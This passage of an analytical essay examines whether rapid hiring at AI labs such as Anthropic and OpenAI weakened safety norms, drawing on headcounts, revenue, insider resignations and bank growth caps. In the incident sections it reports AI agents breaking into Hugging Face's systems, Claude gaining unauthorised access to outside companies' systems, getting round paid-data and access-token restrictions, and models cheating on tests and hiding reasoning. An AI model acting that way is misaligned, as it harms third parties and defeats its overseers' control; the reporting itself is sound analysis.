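Growing by merger requires far less teaching than growing by hiring. If two labs of 1,000 people merge, headcount doubles compared with either lab, so the formula would give a newcomer share of at least 50%, the same as if one lab had hired 1,000 strangers. But after a merger, everyone already has colleagues who can answer questions, and most people can keep doing their old jobs. The merged lab is more likely to have trouble with two sets of norms.

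After xAI's merger with SpaceX, a headcount for the whole company would also include the people who build rockets and satellites, so it would be little help in estimating how many of the people training xAI's models are new.

OpenAI has also grown by buying companies. According to Tetley, in March 2026 it agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing the security of AI systems, and announced plans to buy Astral, which makes tools for programmers. Both are startups, so they probably account for only a small part of the 3,500 people OpenAI plans to add.

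### Where did the new people go?

OpenAI planned to put most of its 2026 hires in product development, engineering, research and sales. Some would specialize in "technical ambassadorship", its term for helping other companies use its tools (The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*). Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to OpenAI's push to sell to businesses, a market where card payment data suggested it was losing customers to Anthropic.

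Safety isn't on that list, but this doesn't show that OpenAI planned to neglect it. Safety staff could easily count as researchers or engineers, and French-Owen wrote that many people at OpenAI were already working on safety systems. Only a count by department would show whether safety teams grew as fast as sales teams.

A company's overall share of newcomers can hide large differences between departments. For example, a lab with 600 researchers and 400 other staff could triple to 3,000 people by hiring 300 researchers and 1,700 others. If nobody left, newcomers would make up 67% of the company, but only 33% of the researchers and 81% of everyone else. The researchers could keep their old habits fairly well, while the people selling and running the product would have few experienced colleagues to learn from.

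The labs have also hired many people who already knew much of the work. Amodei said Anthropic had recruited a lot of senior people, including some from other AI companies. He said it had also hired theoretical physicists because they learn quickly. French-Owen noticed that many of OpenAI's engineers came from Meta and that parts of OpenAI's computer systems resembled Meta's. People hired from other companies may also bring their old employer's norms.

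Very high pay probably helps the labs hire quickly without lowering their standards, because it should attract far more good applicants than an ordinary startup gets. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Only about 3% of OpenAI's people worked there, so pay elsewhere in the company could be different.

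### Is this unusual for a technology company?

Few well-known technology companies have kept up growth like Anthropic's, but at least one has. The table compares the labs with four companies that became very large. The figures for Google and Facebook are those companies' own year-end headcounts.

| Company | Change in employees | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 151 to 7,600 | 1996–1999 | 270% |
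| Anthropic | 85 to 5,300 | January 2023 – September 2026 | 200% |
| OpenAI | 375 to 4,500 | February 2023 – March 2026 | 120% |
| Google | 1,600 to 5,700 | End of 2003 – end of 2005 | 90% |
| Facebook | 2,100 to 4,600 | End of 2010 – end of 2012 | 50% |
| Uber | 12,000 to 22,300 | Mid-2017 – end of 2018 | 50% |

Small companies can grow by a given percentage more easily than large ones, so the fairest comparison is between companies of the same size. At the pace in the table, Google would have taken about 14 months to grow from 2,500 people to 5,300. Anthropic took about seven months, or perhaps nine if the February figure was out of date. Uber was already much larger than either lab, so its slower growth is a less useful comparison.

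Amazon nearly quadrupled its headcount, compared with a tripling at Anthropic, but Anthropic's growth may have been harder to manage. Many of Amazon's recruits probably packed orders or answered customers' questions, and people learn those jobs much faster than they learn to train an AI model or judge whether it is safe.

Smaller AI companies also hired quickly. The Information reported that during 2023 Cohere, which makes language models, grew from 150 people to 275, and Synthesia, which makes AI video software, grew from 139 to 300. Investment probably explains some of this growth, since all these companies had raised large sums.

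### Staff grew more slowly than revenue

Anthropic's headcount looks much less extreme next to its sales. The next table uses annual revenue from the prospectus, as quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Its last row relies on revenue per employee as calculated in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), which divides the past twelve months' revenue by the latest headcount.

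| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Employees at about the end | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 300 | $0.14 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 925 | $0.42 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 2,500 | $1.8 million |
| Year to September 2026 | About $35 billion | 5,300 | $6.6 million |

Revenue grew about 850-fold while the number of employees grew about 18-fold. Anthropic now earns nearly as much per employee as the chipmaker Nvidia ($7.2 million) and more than the server maker Supermicro ($5.6 million). This comparison understates its recent growth. Parekh reports that Anthropic told investors it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $13 million per employee.

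The gap between revenue growth and staff growth was smaller at OpenAI. Its revenue rose 3.5-fold, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026)), while its staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and mid-2025. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that rate, annual revenue would be $5 million to $9 million per employee, depending on how much of its planned hiring OpenAI had done by then.

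As Hoffman would expect, the labs have needed more staff as they gained customers, but far fewer than usual. If Anthropic needed one employee for every $1 million of revenue, it would have about 35,000 employees, nearly all of them new.

High revenue per employee doesn't necessarily make growth easier to manage, though. Bort and colleagues found that complaints about managers at the young companies they studied rose with very fast sales growth but not with hiring. If the labs are similar, their sales growth could strain managers more than their headcount growth does.

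## What has fast growth done inside the AI labs?

Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI for about a year, while its staff roughly tripled. In *Reflections on OpenAI* he wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including how the company communicated, who reported to whom, and how it shipped products, managed people and hired. He admired OpenAI and says he didn't leave over any personal drama, so he had little reason to exaggerate its problems. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, wrote that he hadn't seen such detail about the company's internal culture anywhere else, though the account reflects only one engineer's experience during that year.

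### What broke at OpenAI

French-Owen gives the most detail about the engineers' shared code. He came across about six libraries, or sets of reusable code, for jobs such as managing queues of tasks. The main server program had become "a bit of a dumping ground". He said the shared code failed its automatic tests more often than people might expect, and the tests could take half an hour.

He blames some of these problems on an engineering team that had grown quickly without enough tools, but size alone could explain part of them. Suppose each change an experienced engineer makes has a 0.2% chance of breaking the shared code. A company that makes 100 changes a day would break it on 18% of days, and one that makes 300 would break it on 45%, however slowly it had grown. If two-thirds of those 300 changes came from newcomers who were twice as likely to break something, the figure would be 63%.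 In this invented example, size adds 27 percentage points and inexperience adds another 18.

The duplicated libraries may also have come from the way OpenAI made decisions. It had no central committee to plan its code, so the team doing the work usually decided. People often started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, existed before the company decided to launch one. A slow-growing company that worked this way would duplicate work too, but fast growth probably made this worse, since newcomers are less likely to know that a colleague has already solved their problem.

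French-Owen also noticed that people saw OpenAI differently depending on when they had joined and where they worked. Those who had been there longer tended to see it more as a research lab or a "non-profit for good". He compares the early company to Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bomb. OpenAI then produced a hugely popular consumer app, ChatGPT, and later set out to sell to businesses and governments.

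This could be because there were too few veterans to pass on the older view. But people also choose where they work, and those who joined after ChatGPT had applied to the maker of a famous product rather than to a research lab. They might have disagreed with the veterans about what OpenAI was for even if the veterans had had plenty of time to explain.

### What kept working

OpenAI built Codex in seven weeks, from the first lines of code to the launch. French-Owen was on the team, which had about 17 people, including eight engineers and four researchers. He thinks the project would have failed without such a senior group. When the team needed a few more experienced engineers to meet its deadline, two moved over from ChatGPT the next day.

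So a company full of newcomers can still move very fast on one project, as Tencent did when ten people built WeChat. Not everyone on the OpenAI team had been at the company long. French-Owen had been there for less than a year when the work began, but he had already founded a company. People with experience from elsewhere can evidently do a lot soon after they join.

Codex is weaker evidence about the rest of OpenAI, because a company can't run every project this way for long. The team was under 1% of OpenAI's staff, and it borrowed engineers from the ChatGPT team, which had to do without them. The Codex team also worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and on most weekends. Before the launch, five members stayed up until 4 a.m. to get the main server program running.

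French-Owen thought growth hadn't made OpenAI slow to make decisions. It changed direction quickly when it learned something new, and its executives regularly joined discussions on Slack, the messaging service that staff used for nearly everything. When he first asked about the plan for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one, but OpenAI had started making quarterly plans by the time he wrote his account.

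He also found more safety work than critics of the company might guess. Many people were developing safety systems, mostly for practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and the design of biological weapons. Fewer worked on the danger of AI systems seeking power or rapidly improving themselves. OpenAI hadn't published most of this work, and French-Owen thought it should publish more. His account is good evidence that safety work continued while staff tripled, but weaker evidence of which took priority when safety conflicted with a launch.

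### What do other insiders blame?

French-Owen links OpenAI's problems directly to the growth of its staff. Several other insiders have publicly criticised their labs, but in their quoted remarks they blame other things.

| Person | Lab | Date | What they blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Products taking priority over safety |
| Calvin French-Owen | OpenAI | July 2025 | Growth in staff, with too few tools |
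| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | The race between Anthropic and OpenAI |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | October 2026 | The rush between launches, and fixing problems afterwards |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | Abrupt firings and unclear rules |

Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, wrote as he resigned that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". French-Owen joined that month, so Leike's complaint came before the year in which staff tripled. But OpenAI's staff had already more than doubled since February 2023, so fast hiring could have contributed to what he saw.

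Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). His resignation stood out because Anthropic has made responsible AI development a core part of its identity (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Another researcher, Marks, also described commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and said that more senior employees were more worried (Fortune, 2026). If concern does rise with seniority, a lab that hires many junior people could become less worried on average without anyone changing their mind.

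Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then improving their safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He thinks the failures are getting bigger as AI systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

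After three and a half years, Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI. The company probably had about 440 people when he joined, so at least nine in ten of its staff in March 2026 had arrived after him. By comparison, in a firm that stays the same size and loses 10% of its staff each year, about 69% would have been there longer than he had. When he left, OpenAI lost one of the few people who could tell newcomers from experience how its earlier launches had gone.

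Fast hiring might also have contributed to the rush he describes, because veterans training newcomers have less time for each launch. But that is an inference from Penrose's theory, and in the quote, Robinson blames the way OpenAI launches products.

The three people in the table's last row worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired them. News reports said the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They say they acted within its norms and were not the source of a leak to the press. In an open letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that conduct that had been normal a month earlier could now get people fired. They thought this would make their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

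Their dispute with OpenAI involved partly unwritten rules. Two of them had been investigating an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say nothing like it had happened before, so OpenAI was making up its policies as the investigation went on. Long-serving staff might have been just as unsure what they could tell outsiders. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, and it doesn't blame growth.

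Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and returned in 2025. She coined the term "pacing", which employees across the industry later used in a petition about controlling the speed of AI development. This shows that a recent arrival can introduce a safety norm, not just learn one. The experiments with student groups could not have shown this, because the existing members had already established the most cooperative norm.

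### Are people leaving because of growth?

As a lab grows, more people resign even if each person is no more likely to leave, and news of these resignations can make the lab look as if it is falling apart. If 10% of Anthropic's staff left each year, its departures would have risen from eight or nine a year in early 2023 to about ten a week by September 2026. A few public resignations in one month therefore can't show that morale has fallen.

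The reasons people give for leaving are more useful, though public statements probably overrepresent those who leave unhappy. In February 2026, so many xAI employees announced their departures that Parekh joked about how hard it was to keep up. The same week, an Anthropic researcher left, partly to write poetry. We can't infer much about hiring speed from either event without knowing how many people usually left.

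French-Owen links departures from OpenAI's leadership to growth. Nearly every leader had a drastically different job from two or three years before, and he guesses that this alone explains about 70% of the departures. Hoffman expects something similar when he advises companies to replace managers as each stage passes. A leader can therefore leave because the company has grown, without any quarrel over safety.

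The replacements may affect norms too. French-Owen writes that OpenAI used to promote leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out, but by mid-2025 it was hiring many senior leaders from outside, which he thinks was good for the company. But these leaders had to learn its norms at the same time as the people they managed, many of whom were new hires from Meta.

To test whether fast hiring makes people leave, a lab could track the share of each year's recruits who are still there after 12 months and check whether those who joined when hiring was fastest left sooner. In a staff survey, it could also ask each cohort whether they know whom to tell about a safety problem and whether they expect their manager to support them. A company-wide average would be less useful because it would change as newcomers replaced veterans, even if nobody's opinion changed.

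### Did safety norms weaken?

Concern about AI risk has survived among the labs' much larger staffs. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter started with 1,134 names (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*) and had 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026).

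Korbak and his colleagues count 394 signers at OpenAI, or roughly 9% of its March staff. Many of them must have been fairly new. If 10% of the 375 people at OpenAI in February 2023 left each year, only about 260 would still have been there in July 2026. Even if all of these people had signed, a third of OpenAI's signers would have joined after February 2023.

These newcomers may have been worried about AI before they arrived, so their signatures don't prove that veterans taught them to worry. Signing was also fairly low-risk, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. A better sign of safety culture would be how often people delay a launch when their own manager wants to go ahead with it.

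Some signers did describe pressure inside the labs. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", but he was referring to the speed of the technology rather than of hiring.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety or were out of touch with the risks. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, but the companies employ about 10,000 between them, so the interviews can't show how common these fears are. The most worried people may also be the most likely to talk to a reporter. The article attributes the fears to AI models learning to cheat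 on tests and hide their reasoning, and to pressure on companies to make money.

OpenAI has also reorganised its safety teams. In February 2026 it dissolved its mission alignment team, which was meant to help ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, according to *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026). The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Fast-growing companies reorganise often, so the end of a team could mean that OpenAI moved the work elsewhere or that it cared less about it. What happened to the team's people and its power to delay launches would be better evidence than whether the team kept its name.

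There is also good evidence that OpenAI became more careful in some ways. In August it slowed the release of a model called Astra because of possible cybersecurity risks, and introduced new safety practices (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), the company started a new process in September for staff to report safety issues. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of training. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

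The labs seem to have added formal safety procedures while some insiders lost confidence in the informal culture. Growth could explain this, since a company of 4,500 people can't rely on everyone knowing whom to ask, but the incidents of that summer could also explain it. A source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader change in how labs thought about building more powerful models safely.

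If a lab's precautions stay the same while its models get better at escaping them, it will have more incidents. More frequent or serious incidents therefore wouldn't prove that staff had become careless. Showing that norms had weakened would require evidence that people took fewer precautions with a model of the same ability.

### Do the labs blame staffing for their incidents?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

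Anthropic locates the misconfiguration in the partner's test environment, so the share of newcomers on Anthropic's own staff is a poor explanation for it, though a hurried new recruit could make such a mistake. Anthropic also missed the fourth case in its first search of about 141,000 records. It attributes this to relying on an automated search, which it did because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose quickly.

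In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in Claude's behaviour. Claude had reasoned its way towards convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic classifies these cases by what Claude did, and says they had minimal effects.

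OpenAI's explanations are technical too. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the growing danger to more capable AI systems. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, is organised around containing models during research, monitoring them when staff use them, protecting against misuse after release, and responding to incidents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the November document concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that isolated computing environments can't contain very capable models on their own.

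Anthropic and OpenAI therefore attribute these incidents to weaknesses in models and security, rather than to too few staff, poor training or inexperience. Their explanations give no grounds for linking the incidents to fast hiring, but they do not rule out a link, since a company may not look into its own staffing. The Boeing investigators learned how inexperienced the door team was only by asking its members. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Reviewers could ask who set up and checked each test, how long those people had worked at the company and who had trained them.

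### Separating hiring from everything else

Headcount, revenue, funding, competition and the abilities of AI models all rose together. Each could make a lab less careful, or make the same level of care inadequate, so a worsening record can't show which of them is responsible.

Competition, rather than fast hiring, could plausibly explain why AI labs have loosened their safety guardrails. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes executives who fear that holding back means losing the lead. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, and had to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe enough (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). A lab with constant headcount would have faced the same pressures.

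Competition may also cause harm by driving fast hiring. A lab may hire quickly because it fears a rival, leaving its veterans no time to check the newcomers' work. Coxon could then be right to blame the race even if slower hiring would have prevented some of the harm.

Comparing teams inside one lab would help, because they face the same rivals and investors and often use the same models. For team i in month t, a simple version is:

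**mistakes = aᵢ + dₜ + b × newcomer shareᵢₜ + random error**

Here aᵢ allows for some teams always doing riskier work, and dₜ covers whatever affects every team that month, such as a new model or a rival's launch. The number b measures how mistakes change with a team's newcomer share.

Suppose one team's newcomer share rises from 20% to 70%, and its serious mistakes rise from 4 to 9 per thousand code changes. Another team stays at 20%, and its mistakes rise from 4 to 7. Since the second team had three extra mistakes without growing, hiring might explain only two of the first team's five.

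Even those two might not, because managers often add people to teams that are already in trouble. Accidental differences in hiring would be better evidence, as when visa delays kept one team's recruits from starting for six months. Teams also share code and borrow each other's experts, so a growing team can cause mistakes in one that isn't growing, and comparing the two would then make hiring look less harmful than it was.

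Anthropic's history offers another test. For more than a year after November 2024, its headcount grew less than half as fast as before, while its revenue kept growing roughly tenfold a year. If inexperience was the main problem, mistakes per piece of work should have become less common in 2025 as the share of newcomers fell. If it was commercial pressure, mistakes should have stayed about as common or become more so.

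AI-written code complicates that comparison. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. A change in the number of coding mistakes could therefore reflect a change in the model rather than in staff training. Anthropic would need to count the mistakes people made separately from the Claude mistakes people missed, and record how long each of those people had worked there.

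## What reduces the cost of growing fast, and do the labs do it?

A lab can take precautions against the costs of fast hiring before anyone has measured those costs. Much of the public information about these precautions concerns Anthropic, whose leaders often talk about its culture.

### Hiring people who already share the values

Newcomers need less teaching if they already agree with the company's goals. In the simplified model of culture above, hiring such people helped most when the firm was growing fast.

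Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024) that the company has held a culture interview "since day one". She advised growing companies to write down what each value looks like in practice and assess candidates against that. Otherwise, she said, interviewers go by "vibes" and favour people like themselves.

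In August 2026, Axios' *Scoop* reported that an interviewer had asked an applicant how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remember a milder version about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a script, and they also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. Two former employees said the stock question wasn't originally part of the interview.

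Candidates have a strong incentive to give the right answer. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews, which the founder of one coaching company pointed out is cheap if it adds $200,000 to a salary. One person wrote anonymously that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. If honest answers count against people, candidates who hide their doubts may do better.

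An interview that tests whether applicants put the mission before money can become less useful as a lab gets richer. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of applicants do, and that the interview passes 90% of them and 30% of the rest. About 82% of those who pass would then put the mission first. If coaching raises the pass rate for the rest to 70%, that share falls to 66%. If high pay also attracts so many other applicants that only 30% of all applicants put the mission first, the share falls to 36%.

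Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to an Axios source. Even if a lab could judge applicants' sincerity perfectly, it couldn't tell how they would behave when a manager wants to launch and a test result looks odd.

### Talking to the whole company

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good. Every two weeks he talks to the whole company for an hour, working from a three- or four-page document, and answers questions. His subjects include Anthropic's models and products, the AI industry and world politics. He also responds to employees' concerns on Slack. He said that leaders of a 2,500-person company can no longer explain the mission to each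 person individually.

Weber's experiment gives some reason to think this helps, because his growing groups stayed cooperative only when newcomers knew the group's history and everyone knew that they did. A talk that most of the company attends can create this shared knowledge. But Weber's newcomers had seen what the other players achieved, whereas Amodei's audience hears what a leader thinks. Newcomers might learn more about safety norms from the story of a particular launch, including who delayed it and what happened to them.

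Amodei can address 5,300 people in the same time as 2,500, but he has less time for each person individually as the company grows. Suppose he works 50 hours a week and spends 20 of them on culture. Divided equally, those 20 hours would have given each employee 14 minutes a week when Anthropic had 85 people, 29 seconds at 2,500 and 14 seconds at 5,300. If he takes ten questions at each talk, the average employee at a company of 5,300 would get to ask one about every 20 years.

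Amodei thinks that Anthropic has done "an extraordinarily good job" of holding together and that people at some other AI companies have increasingly fought each other. He isn't a neutral judge and gave no measurements. He said Anthropic surveys its staff, so it could check whether recent hires understand its priorities as well as veterans do.

### Structured training

A company with structured onboarding decides in advance what newcomers must learn, who will teach them and how to check that they have learned it. Mentors then spend less time working out what to cover, and gaps in what newcomers have learned are easier to notice. Bauer and colleagues found only correlational evidence for even a simple step, meeting the manager on the first day.

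Pal's Sudden Service, an American fast-food chain, has a much more thorough training system. Harvard Business School professor Gary Pisano describes it in *How Fast Should Your Company Really Grow*, a Harvard Business Review article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership. Pal's trains workers for weeks on each process. They must pass a test before they can make food for customers, and they retake it periodically. Pal's gets one order in 3,600 wrong, compared with one in 15 across the industry.

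Training explains only part of Pal's results, because Pal's also has a short menu and specifies every step, down to where the ketchup goes. AI research is much harder to specify, but a lab could certify people for narrower tasks, such as confirming that a test environment has no internet access before running an AI agent in it. The NTSB recommended something similar for Boeing's factory.

Structured training reduces the mentoring load on veterans, though they still have to do some of the teaching. The labs seem to have said much less publicly about how they train newcomers than about how they choose them, so it is hard to tell how close their training comes to a system like Pal's.

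### Choosing a slower rate

Finance chiefs routinely calculate how fast a company can grow without borrowing money or selling shares. Pisano (2024) thinks leaders should also calculate how fast the company's skills, management systems and culture allow it to grow, since any of these can limit growth before money does. This is close to Penrose's limit, but Pisano wants companies to calculate it in advance.

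Pal's does this with store managers. A candidate usually needs three years of preparation to run a store, and the chain opens a new store only when a candidate is ready. It has grown from 3 restaurants in 1985 to 31, or about 6% a year, and it earns $2,500 per square foot, compared with $650 at a typical burger chain. Pisano contrasts Pal's with B.good, which opened eight restaurants in its first eight years and then expanded to 69 by 2019. B.good struggled to find local suppliers in each new region and franchisees who shared its founders' philosophy.

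These cases illustrate the argument but can't prove it. Pal's might have made more money in total by growing faster, even with more mistakes. Pisano also accepts that a company in a market with network effects may have good reasons to hurry, provided it weighs them against the harm.

Anthropic slowed its hiring in 2024. That November, according to Contrary Research, Amodei said that "talent density beats talent mass". But by 2026 the company was growing about as fast as before. A hiring limit that leaders set for themselves may not last when demand rises.

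### Limits set by a regulator

Regulators have capped the growth of at least two banks until they improved their controls.

| | N26 | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator capped | New customers, at 50,000 a month and later 60,000 | Total assets, at about $1.95 trillion |
| When | 2021 to 2024 | 2018 to 2025 |
| What the bank had to fix | IT risk and outsourcing; a related order covered money laundering | Board oversight and risk management |
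| What followed | New restrictions in 2025 | The regulator ended the whole order in 2026 |

The regulator of the German online bank N26, BaFin (2021), attributed the bank's weak risk management to its "substantial growth" and appointed a special commissioner to monitor the fixes. BaFin expected slower growth to free resources for checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious transactions.

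N26 spent more than €100 million on compliance over two years, according to Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024), but its controls didn't improve at once. Finextra's *BaFin lifts N26 customer onboarding cap* reports that BaFin fined the bank €9.2 million because in 2022, when the cap on new customers was already in force, it was systematically late in filing reports of suspected money laundering.

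The cap gave N26 time to improve, but the bank still struggled to meet BaFin's requirements. RTÉ reports that a special audit in 2024, the year the cap ended, found serious deficiencies in how N26 handled risks, complaints and lending. In December 2025, BaFin appointed another monitor and barred N26 from issuing new mortgages in the Netherlands. By then N26 had spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls, according to Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025).

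Wells Fargo, a much larger American bank, was dealing with a sales scandal that broke in 2016. The Federal Reserve (2018) said the bank had prioritised growth without managing its main risks, and that serious problems hadn't been properly reported to the board. The Fed capped the bank's assets, and Wells Fargo agreed to replace four directors within the year. The bank expected the cap to cut its profit that year by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*).

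The cap lasted more than seven years. To get it removed, Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and have outsiders review the work, according to the Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its order in March 2026, after a second outside review, and said the repairs had taken nearly a decade. The controls evidently improved, but the cap may not be the reason, because the bank also got new directors and detailed instructions. The bank also continued to incur penalties after 2018. House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed several in a letter to the Federal Reserve, including a $35 million fine over the bank's treatment of investment clients.

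Neither regulator limited headcount, so both banks could hire as many compliance staff as they needed. A cap on an AI lab's total staff would also stop it from hiring safety researchers. A cap on new customers, or on how often the lab releases models, would slow the growth of its workload and still let it strengthen its safety teams.

### Rules and outside checks

A written rule lets newcomers do the right thing before they have absorbed the culture, and an independent check can catch their mistakes if they don't. Both take up staff time and cause delays, even when nothing is wrong. Rules also need someone to enforce them. Boeing required a record of the door plug's removal, but nobody created one.

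A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic had pledged not to train AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, citing competition and a lack of regulation.

Anthropic's leaders would find it harder to rewrite the company's ownership structure, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to consist of independent trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Employees get shares that carry votes only on limited matters.

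Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, this check depends partly on shared norms, and roughly two-thirds of employees in September 2026 had joined within the previous year. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

A board is too far from daily work to notice a badly configured test. Outside evaluators working inside the lab would be more likely to notice one, and Mowshowitz understands from the filing that Anthropic is willing to have them. But like new hires, they would need veterans' time to learn how the lab works.

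### Using AI instead of hiring

A lab that can get more work out of AI may need fewer new hires. Patel argued in his interview with Amodei that an AI should be far easier to bring into a company than a person, since it can read all the company's Slack messages in minutes. A company also takes a risk on each person it hires, whereas it can run many copies of an AI model it has already vetted, though any fault in that model will be in every copy.

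*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the AI agents Anthropic employees directed worked six hours for every hour worked by a person. The study also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

AI seems to have changed whom Anthropic hires more than how many people it hires. The junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. Yet the company tripled in size within a year. It might have hired more people without AI, but newcomers still made up a very large share of its staff.

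Senior recruits should need less mentoring, though they are still new to Anthropic's norms. If the company keeps hiring few juniors, it will train fewer of its own future experts.

Managing agents takes up experienced people's attention, leaving less for newcomers. Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents waiting for a person cause 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

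This could tighten Penrose's limit. In the earlier example of a firm that triples in a year, mentoring took half of veterans' time. If managing agents took another 22%, veterans would have 28% left for everything else. Agents could offset this by answering newcomers' questions, though probably not those about unwritten norms.

These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the AI it is evaluating. It published the study shortly before its stock market listing. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Higher output also doesn't show that people are checking the work properly.

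In January 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI would "dramatically slow down" its growth because it could do much more with fewer people, IT Brief UK reports. He wanted to avoid hiring aggressively and then discovering that AI could do the work, according to Futurism. But by March OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff that year and had expanded its San Francisco offices to more than a million square feet, according to Fortune (2026).

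### What if less careful rivals keep growing?

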